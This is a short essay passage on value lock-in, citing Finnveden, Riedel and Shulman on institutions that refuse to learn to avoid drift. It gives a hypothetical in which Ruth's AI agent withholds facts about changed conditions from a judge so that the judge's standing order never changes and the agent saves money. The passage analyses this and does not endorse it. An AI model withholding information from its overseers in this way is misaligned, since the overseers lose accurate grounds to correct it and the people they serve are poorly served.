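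An institution that fears drift enough can also refuse to learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, stop investigating philosophy or even halt technological progress. It could then keep indefinitely values that it would have given up on reflection. They hope that few institutions would choose this, and suggest that a good one might stay stable except for a few sources of change it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

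Ruth's agent could do a small version of this by never telling the judge about spoken text, implants or children elsewhere. The judge would order braille lessons for the town's blind children every year, and the agent would find no sign of drift. The agent would also save $380,000 a year until someone made it tell the judge about conditions in 2060.
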